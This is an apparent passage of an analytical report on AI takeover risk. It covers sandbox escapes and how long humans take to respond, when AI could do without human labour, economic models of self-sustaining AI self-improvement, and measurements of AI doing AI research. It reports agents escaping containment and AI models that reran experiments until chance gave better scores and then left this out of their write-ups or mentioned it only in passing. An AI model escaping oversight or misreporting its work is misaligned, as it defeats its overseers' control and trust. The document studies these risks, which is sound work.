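These calculations treat any hidden escape as the end of the intermediate period, which is too strict. If people find and remove escaped systems before they become entrenched, an imperfect sandbox can still delay takeover for years. The speed of the human response then matters most. In July, Hugging Face took two days to remove the agents, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that the agents were its own. According to Transformer, detecting the unwanted behaviour took at least several days in each of that summer's cases, and sometimes weeks or months. An AI that could entrench itself in a week would have had time to do so.

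These cases probably understate what containment can do. The companies had turned off safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. METR thinks the filters OpenAI uses on its public models would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, and OpenAI maintains that its production monitoring would have flagged the incident. OpenAI has since begun to tighten its network restrictions and watch agents' reasoning more closely. Most of the failures were ordinary ones that engineers know how to fix, such as a shared password, a misunderstanding about internet access, and an alert that staff didn't think was urgent.

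Ordinary failures are the hardest to rule out, since any large organisation keeps producing new ones. According to rud.is, Anthropic had a gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse for eleven months before anyone noticed. A capable AI might try to hide such a gap, which nobody was doing in this case.

Isolation also costs developers revenue, because a model that is only allowed to talk is worth much less to customers than an agent that can use the internet, change files and run software. Developers are therefore likely to keep loosening containment even if no AI argues for it, and an AI that did argue for it would find many people who already agreed.

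### Doing without human workers

An AI that had permanently escaped would still depend on people to mine metals, make chips and repair power lines. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 exchange in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when this dependence will end. They define self-sufficient AI as AI that could maintain itself and keep growing its own population if every human died.

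Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within 10 years. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens in the next 20 years at less than 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%.

Much of the disagreement is about robots. Factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that they mainly lack good enough brains, which AI progress would supply, and that manufacturers could then expand production quickly. Lee thinks the bodies are also inadequate. Human hands have a sense of touch that no robot can match, and a human body lasts for decades, while a prototype may need repairs after a few days. He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a robot that can do everything a person can to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable ones.

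A rough calculation shows why durability matters. If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would make about 10 million in total over ten years, which fits Cotra's forecast fairly well. But if each robot broke down for good after a week, even an output of 10 million a year would keep only about 190,000 working at any one time.

Lee is pessimistic because simpler machines have been slow to come into use. Six years earlier he wrote about small delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. They needed no major breakthrough, but they still aren't widespread. Self-driving cars handled 99% of situations long before they were safe enough to run without a driver. He expects most work to go the same way, with specialised machines doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person doing the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can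 do everything. Cotra replies that AI first automated narrow intellectual tasks such as chess, then acquired many skills at about the same time through training on a very broad range of material. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, which experienced workers have but nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again, because thousands of people each know how to deal with the quirks of particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error, doing the job badly at first. Lee doubts that replacing the staff would speed up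 a chip factory very much, so the incentive to train AI for this work may be weaker than she thinks.

Cotra also considers a route that doesn't need robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory work to develop tiny self-replicating machines based on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades. They disagree about how fast a very intelligent system could invent new technology, and neither has much evidence.

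Full self-sufficiency is a stricter requirement than takeover, because an AI could irreversibly control people whose labour it still needed. Cotra calls self-sufficiency a late milestone and is more interested in how many people AI depends on. She guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could manage with people it had bribed, threatened or won over. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society through workers wearing cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots could replace those workers. He thinks it would still need far more than thousands of people, because someone has to be present at each mine and each broken cable. He also hopes people wouldn't tolerate being managed this way.

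Persuasion could therefore make up for a lack of robots. KAP imagines a following of 25% to 30% of the public, which in the United States would be roughly 85 to 100 million people. That is more than enough if only numbers matter, but few of them would know how to run a chip factory, and none would live near the mine in Chile. They could also change their minds and stop working, so the AI would have to keep persuading them for as long as it needed their labour.

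## Mathematical models of whether self-improvement would sustain itself

An AI that improved itself fast enough might not need human followers for long. It could design better robots, get past stronger containment and plan further ahead than the people trying to stop it. How soon that could happen depends partly on whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up or gradually slow down, a question economists have modeled.

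### The loop from research to capability and back

An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1% and everything else stays the same. If 1% more fertiliser gives a farmer 0.4% more wheat, the elasticity is 0.4. Elasticities multiply along a chain, so if 1% more wheat gives a baker 0.5% more bread, the elasticity of bread to fertiliser is 0.2.

Cunningham and colleagues build their model of AI progress in three steps. In the first, taken from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones, researchers raise algorithmic efficiency, and the level already reached affects how hard the next improvement is to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so progress slows if the research team stays the same size. In the second step, efficiency raises capability, because halving the compute an algorithm needs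 is worth as much as doubling the compute available. In the third, more capable AI helps researchers raise efficiency further.

If the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed, AI progress keeps speeding up when

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises after a lasting 1% increase in research effort, and it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The other two terms are ordinary elasticities. Progress continues at a constant rate if the product of the three terms, called the loop strength, is exactly 1, and slows down if it is below 1.

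### What the available numbers imply

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use Epoch AI's data on compute and ECI scores to put the response of capability to efficiency at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

They have almost no direct evidence of how much research effort increases with capability, so they calculate how much it would have to increase for self-improvement to sustain itself. The response must exceed 1/6.5, so each ECI point must add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

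The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that it makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.087, or about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 ≈ 0.56.

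A loop that weak still speeds up progress. If a company raises its research effort by 10%, the better AI that results adds another 5.6%, the AI after that adds 3.2%, and the increases eventually total about 23%. A loop of strength *k* multiplies the effect of extra outside inputs by 1/(1 − *k*), which is about 2.3 here.

METR's finding that Anthropic has roughly doubled its pace is therefore compatible with a loop strength below 1, even though, as Rodriguez reports, METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI. *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) mentions sceptics who point out that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Acceleration would be self-sustaining only if it continued after that spending stopped growing, and no leading company has tried holding its spending flat.

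The calibration is also sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research inputs still tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and each ECI point would need to add only about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But research inputs may also be growing faster, which would lower the return. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

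### Why the trend in uplift matters

The 9% is an average over a period when AI went from questionably useful to very useful, so the latest ECI points have probably added more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

A simple calculation shows how close the threshold may be. Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year and the uplift is already large. If the uplift doubles every 5 months, each point adds about 11% to output and the loop strength is 0.72. If it doubles every 3.5 months, each point adds about 16% and the loop strength is 1.03. So a difference of six weeks in the doubling time decides the answer. (The uplift has to be large already because early doublings mean little. A worker whose output rises from 1.1 to 1.2 times normal gets twice as much help from AI as before but does only 9% more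 work.)

Faster progress on the ECI also means the uplift has to grow faster for self-improvement to sustain itself, because the condition depends on how much uplift each point adds. At 28 points a year, the uplift would have to double about every two months.

Research effort grows less than coding uplift suggests, because faster coding gives researchers no extra compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. If AI made that labor four times as productive and nothing else changed, a standard economic model implies that research effort would grow about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). Each ECI point would then have added about 3% to research effort, and the loop strength would be only 0.19. Engineers may also overestimate their own uplift, in which case the loop strength would be even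 lower.

### If AI did all the research

These figures describe research that people still direct. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider AI that can do all of the research, from choosing questions to testing new systems. Each time software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers. If labour were the only input that mattered, research effort would rise in step with efficiency, and progress would accelerate as long as the return to research was above 1.

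*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares estimates of this return. Eth and Davidson put it between 1 and 4. Other researchers have measured it in particular fields.

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
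| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. This helps explain why Cunningham and colleagues find the loop too weak to sustain itself today, while Eth and Davidson think an intelligence explosion is plausible. The loop could strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, but its strength might not exceed 1 until AI does nearly all of it.

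Tadepalli objects that models of this kind let many weak researchers replace one excellent researcher, although no number of first-year students could do the work of the best people in the field. Tadepalli's own model therefore requires AI to improve in both capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, meaning how much work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, more and more AI researchers wait for humans to finish the tasks that AI can't do. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, so each gets less.

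Tadepalli calculates a return of 1.07 for efficiency by dividing efficiency's growth rate (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold). For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that still needs humans. This gives a return of 3.45, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint.

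Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect only disagreement among published estimates. Efficiency growth matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

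Tadepalli's 1.07 is close to the 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, but the two figures aren't independent because both rely partly on the same studies of algorithmic progress and company headcounts. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments.

### Experiments, human tasks and data

An AI that thinks of a better training method usually has to test it. If compute for experiments doesn't grow, a million AIs doing research might spend most of their time waiting for results. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates software progress with a fixed amount of experimental compute. The outcome of any such simulation depends on how well extra thinking can substitute for experiments.

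Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which is above 1 if one can readily replace the other and below 1 if each depends on the other. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs start out equally important, ten times as much labour with the same compute would raise research effort only 1.8-fold, and even unlimited labour would no more than double it.

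Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily compute and labour can substitute for each other in AI research. They got contradictory results from two ways of measuring compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes. But experiments also grew along with the models. When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by how many near-frontier experiments it could run, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages and the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

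If the first answer is right, AI labour could drive an explosion. If the second is right, an explosion would require each improvement to make the next one easier to find. But if improvements did work that way, human researchers could have started an explosion without AI.

The data can't settle which estimate is right. They include only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that compute for research was always a third of compute for training. If that ratio changed much, the second estimate could be badly wrong. The answer also depends on whether AI gets better at predicting large training runs from small experiments. If it does, the same compute will allow more useful tests every year.

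Tasks that only humans can do limit acceleration in a similar way. If AI does 90% of research tasks at no cost, and research needs every task in fixed proportions, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth and total output can rise at most tenfold. If tasks can partly substitute for one another, as Tadepalli's central estimate assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. At 50% automation, the limits are twofold with fixed proportions and about sixfold with partial substitution. Human tasks are therefore likely to slow progress most while AI can do only about half of the research.

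Data could also be a constraint, because some researchers think most algorithmic progress has really come from better training data. Filtering text from the internet may give a one-time gain. Later stages of training need realistic practice tasks, and AI could help make them. Cunningham and colleagues think developers have only begun to learn how to do this well.

### Retraining time and spurts that stall

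For progress to become explosive, each round of self-improvement must also be quick. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) concludes that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the time each round takes rapidly approaches zero. If the first round takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, even infinitely many rounds take only eight months, whereas AI would complete just two rounds in that time if each took four months.

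Training and testing a new model takes a while, which is a real obstacle to the most extreme scenarios. The delay matters less for the gap between persuasion and takeover, because an AI needs only a finite amount of improvement to be able to take over. Two or three rounds of self-improvement might be enough if each brought a large gain.

Acceleration could also begin and then stall. Suppose a training process has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even making that stage free would only halve the total cost, because the other stage would cost as much as before. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already gets 50% of a chip's theoretical performance can at most double its speed.

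Cunningham and colleagues think such spurts are likely, because AI will probably be better at some parts of model training than others. A spurt that halved the compute needed for training would add about 4.5 ECI points, or roughly four months of progress at 14 points a year. That could close a small gap between persuasion and takeover but would hardly narrow a large one.

### Using revenue to buy more compute

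Better AI also earns money, which its developer can spend on more chips and data. The simple condition leaves out this feedback loop. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Davidson and colleagues (2026) show how to combine several loops. They arrange the elasticities in a matrix, a grid of numbers that records how strongly each input affects the growth of every other. Progress accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, a measure of its overall feedback, exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues adopt this framework.

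Feedback loops that are too weak to sustain themselves separately can sustain each other. For example, if software progress and chip production each have a feedback strength of 0.6 on their own, and each boosts the other with a strength of 0.5, the matrix of these strengths has a largest eigenvalue of 1.1. Because this is above 1, progress accelerates.

In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the contributions of the different loops add up. If the research loop has a strength of 0.56, the loops through revenue would have to contribute another 0.44 to bring the total to 1. This seems possible, since AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. But factories and data centres take years to build, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Investors also finance much of the companies' spending and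 could stop if they lost confidence.

### Naam's estimate of a much weaker loop

The technology writer and novelist Ramez Naam argued in a September 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which implies a present strength of 0.1 to 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56 would need to be only 1.8 times as large for the loop to sustain itself.

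Differences over what counts as research effort can explain much of this disagreement. The figure of 0.56 is based on counting a fourfold uplift in engineering as a fourfold increase in research. Naam stresses in a second essay, from October, that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the small units of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. The table shows what different increases in research over the same 16 ECI points would imply, with the other values unchanged.

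| Increase in research effort | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength | How much stronger it must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8.7% | 0.56 | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold | 4.3% | 0.28 | 3.6 times |
| 1.6-fold | 2.9% | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
| 1.3-fold | 1.6% | 0.11 | 9.4 times |

If Naam's range is right, AI has therefore raised research effort by roughly 30% to 60%. The number of experiments is probably a better measure of effort than lines of code or tokens, but it doesn't measure improvements in quality. If AI helped researchers choose more informative experiments, research effort could have grown by well over 60%.

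Naam also compares benchmarks with real research. OpenAI's models succeeded without human help on 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and on 80% of tasks that would take about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from benchmark scores would give GPT-5.6 Sol the same 80% success rate on tasks of about four hours.

Tadepalli's calculation depends only on how fast the time horizon grows, so a short horizon does not by itself undermine it. A more serious problem is Naam's observation that results in July 2026 were similar to the average for the first seven months of the year. If the horizon for real research has stopped growing, AI isn't taking over more of the research, and the capability condition fails. But researchers probably give better models harder or vaguer tasks, which could keep the success rate flat while the models improve.

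### Whether more agents would help

In the October essay, Naam argues that running many AI agents in parallel solves more problems but does little to solve harder ones. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on hard problems grew at most with the logarithm of the number of agents, and sometimes stopped. Under logarithmic returns, going from 10,000 agents to a billion would slightly more than double what they achieve. By contrast, Eth and Davidson assume in an illustrative model that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues (2026), whose model Naam also criticises, assume that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast.

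An experiment by METR also supports this view. When agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, their gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements. *Lossy self-improvement*, another sceptical essay from 2026, predicts more friction and repetition as developers add agents and compute.

However, AI research consists largely of separate problems, and Naam accepts that more agents can solve those faster. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That doesn't show that 10,000 were necessary, since nobody has reported what 100 could have done. Even if adding agents achieves little, self-improvement can still work by making each agent more capable, which is what Cunningham and colleagues' main calculation describes.

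The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), expects AI to get better at AI research the way it did at mathematics, where it improved abruptly once it could practise on problems with checkable answers. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work each week as a human, because it would work faster and never stop. This is a good reason to expect research labour to become abundant, but it doesn't show that compute for experiments will too.

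The same article points out that even at today's steady pace, AI would become superhuman in most areas within fairly few years. So even if Naam is right that the loop is far too weak to sustain itself, the interval between persuasion and takeover may not be long, because companies could still improve AI by adding chips and people.

### A narrow acceleration and the order of the abilities

The self-improvement loop needs AI to get better at AI research, and other abilities might lag behind. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, used to improve algorithms, from broad capability, used across the wider economy. They think narrow capability is more likely to accelerate first, along with other work that a computer can check quickly, such as mathematics and programming. Broad capability would also accelerate only if better algorithms kept raising it, which might not happen if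 broad skills depend on data that algorithms can't supply.

Unlike most persuasion, much of hacking belongs on the narrow side, because its results are easy to check. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, each tenfold increase in compute added about 1.6 points to persuasion. If better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, even a thousandfold gain in efficiency would add only about 5 points.

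A narrow acceleration would therefore bring AI closer to takeover without much changing how persuasive it is in short conversations. It could quickly end the stage KAP describes, because the two abilities KAP's AI lacks, improving itself and seizing infrastructure, depend heavily on narrow skills. But the strategic and physical abilities that takeover also requires could improve slowly, and AI might still need people's cooperation for years.

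*How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* (2026), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that rapid gains confined mainly to mathematics and coding are unlikely to transform society soon, because most jobs need other skills. The post makes an exception for military and security software, where one AI far ahead of the rest could upset the balance of power. According to the post, this would be much less of a problem if many companies sold similar systems.

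Faster progress in a few abilities might also spread to others. AI working only to raise scores on research benchmarks could discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that such a discovery could quickly improve other abilities. AI might then get better at strategy and persuasion soon after it gets better at hacking, and the period in which it depends on human cooperation could shrink from years to months.

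## Measurements of how much AI research AI can already do

Cunningham and colleagues had to rely on engineers' reports of their own productivity to judge how much AI speeds up research. More direct evidence came in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on what AI does in their laboratories and outside researchers gave AI whole research projects to carry out alone. AI writes most of the code inside the companies and does a growing share of the work on experiments, but it has mostly failed in the outside tests.

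### What AI does inside the companies

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reports that the typical engineer was then adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

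Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of research, because Anthropic would never have spent four years on them.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. In October, the median researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at list prices. These figures, like the hundredfold rise in coding agents' share of OpenAI's research compute, measure how much researchers use agents, so time spent on a hopeless idea counts as much as time spent finding an important bug.

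Success rates are more informative. OpenAI estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work, as the table shows. Two of the table's figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the same data.

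| Kind of work | Share that agents completed alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The October figures suggest that AI is making progress on real research tasks, at least longer ones, despite Naam's earlier worry that progress was flat in the months to July. OpenAI warns that the figures may have risen partly because researchers changed which tasks they hand over to AI.

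Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of this work in August. No task that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

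### Problems with a fixed goal and a score

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic can't expect similar gains in real training.

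Records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, are hard to improve because people have already found the easy improvements. One version counts training steps and lets entrants change only the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model) and some settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), agents running GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked on this version for two weeks and beat the human record of 2,990 steps with a run of 2,930.

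That is an improvement of 2%, and it took about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours of chip time. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, each 1% cost about $14,000. METR (2026) estimated that each 1% improvement in the main contest takes about $2,500 of human labour. The comparison is very rough, since the two contests differ and the human figure leaves out computing costs, but it suggests that the agents won largely by trying many things.

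METR used the main contest for its experiment in which agents' gains levelled off. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made those gains. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also seemed to improve, but their progress vanished when METR retested their final programs, because they had only been selecting lucky runs. METR compares the levelling off to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the low branches fills its basket faster than a person at first, but it gains little by returning to the same tree. METR adds that the models' training data may have included some of the contest's winning ideas, so an AI entry isn't necessarily a discovery.

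Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant that it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, reached 97% for about $18,000 of compute.

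The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, so the human researchers might have narrowed the difference with more time. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, this was a real research question, and the agents made much more progress on it than the two humans did.

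### Whole projects without help

Published papers are hard to use as a test of whether AI can do original research, because a model may have read them. A team centred at Princeton University avoided this problem by using two papers that were not yet public, with the help of their authors. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls the method a "shadow evaluation". An agent received a paper's research question, six days, $3,000 to spend on running its model, and chips for experiments. The paper's original authors then reviewed what the agent wrote.

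The reviewers rejected both papers. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* gives the scores as 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, had no trouble with the engineering. They read the literature, set up their machines and ran hundreds of experiments with no human help. They also proposed some research directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course again.

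The agents had access to AI reviewing tools, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. Neither agent spent half its budget, and one declared its project finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. According to R&D World, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days and couldn't use the remaining 100 hours.

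Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. The team's leaders are well-known sceptics of explosive AI progress, though they recruited some collaborators who disagree with them. A better scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) might help, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that a second model with a different scaffold failed in the same ways.

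Epoch AI's test had a clearer score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the human researchers' paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

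GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its method also slowed training, so it achieved only 15% of the gain when training time was held equal. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out.

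The standard was demanding, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had already succeeded. Many human teams with the same 3,000 hours would also have failed to match it, but a careful team would have reported the failure. The misleading write-ups are probably the more serious finding, because people save much less time by using an AI researcher if they have to check everything it reports.

### Results for newer models

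Most of these tests used models from before September 2026, and AI has improved since. Owen and Bye also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which both seemed to have memorized the published technique in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding the technique, though its output didn't mention where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried the same but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, so the newer models had trouble carrying out a good idea even when they didn't have to come up with it.

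Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine models 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. Inc. Russia reports that none of the 135 resulting papers met all the requirements of the scientists who set the problems. About 114 failed an honesty check, usually because they described work the AI hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 honest papers out of 15, compared with six for GPT-5.6 Sol and four for Claude Opus 5.5. But GPT-6 Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its ratings of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so its lead may partly reflect a preference for its own work.

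The newest models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were among those that fell short in Hong's test, but the test didn't require them to invent training methods. The companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR examined some of these at Anthropic and saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

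### Why horizons of hours and minutes can both be right

METR estimated that Mythos Preview could complete 80% of coding tasks that take people three hours, while the equivalent task length for OpenAI's own research tasks was only about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026. Naam sees this difference as a reason to distrust forecasts based on benchmarks.

Part of the contrast comes from using 80% horizons. METR usually reports 50% horizons, and Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours, five times its 80% horizon. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of roughly two hours in October. At 50%, both horizons are therefore in hours, though the internal one is still much shorter than the benchmark's.

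The rest probably comes from differences between the tasks. A benchmark task has complete instructions and a definite right answer, whereas a researcher's request may depend on things that only the team knows. A "15-minute task" inside a laboratory can also be quite difficult, because someone who has written the same kind of code for years may do in 15 minutes what takes a newcomer two hours.

The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. If agents had an independent 80% chance of completing each 15 minutes of work, they would complete a three-hour task only 0.8^12, or about 7%, of the time. They completed 23% of three-hour tasks in March and 46% in October. These results would fit if agents can do some kinds of work for hours but fail at others almost immediately.

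An agent that often fails can still save time. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and the person does it by hand whenever the agent fails. Using the agent saves time on average if instructing it and checking its work take less than 0.46 × 3 hours, or about 83 minutes. Checking whether a program runs may take five minutes, but finding out that an agent repeated its training runs until one scored well by chance could take all day.

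The short internal horizon is good evidence that AI can't yet do research alone, but it doesn't show that AI adds little to the work of researchers who supervise it.

### Estimates of uplift

The best way to measure uplift is to randomly assign which tasks people do with AI. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that the developers were 19% slower with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence of how AI affects developers' speed in 2026. Most later estimates still call for caution, because they rely on people's own judgments and these developers misjudged their speed.

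| Source | Estimated effect on individual work |
|---|---|
| METR's trial, early 2025 | 19% slower |
| METR's survey | About 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic's survey, March 2026 | About 4 times as productive |
| Anthropic's informal polls, October 2026 | About 12 times as productive |

Anthropic asked 130 research employees how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was fourfold. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also cites METR's research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's employees also have reasons to think well of their product. METR considered the October polls, which employees answered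 quickly on Slack, very weak evidence.

OpenAI asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer to one question was 40% of their team's staff. If a team with agents and 60% of its people would produce as much as the full team without agents, and output is proportional to the number of people, the agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. That is far below 12, although this question was hypothetical too.

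Researchers can also measure how quickly a company's models improve. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused about 80% of this increase, as METR estimates, AI alone raised the pace by around 70%.

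METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but it is much less sure how large the acceleration was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR found most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

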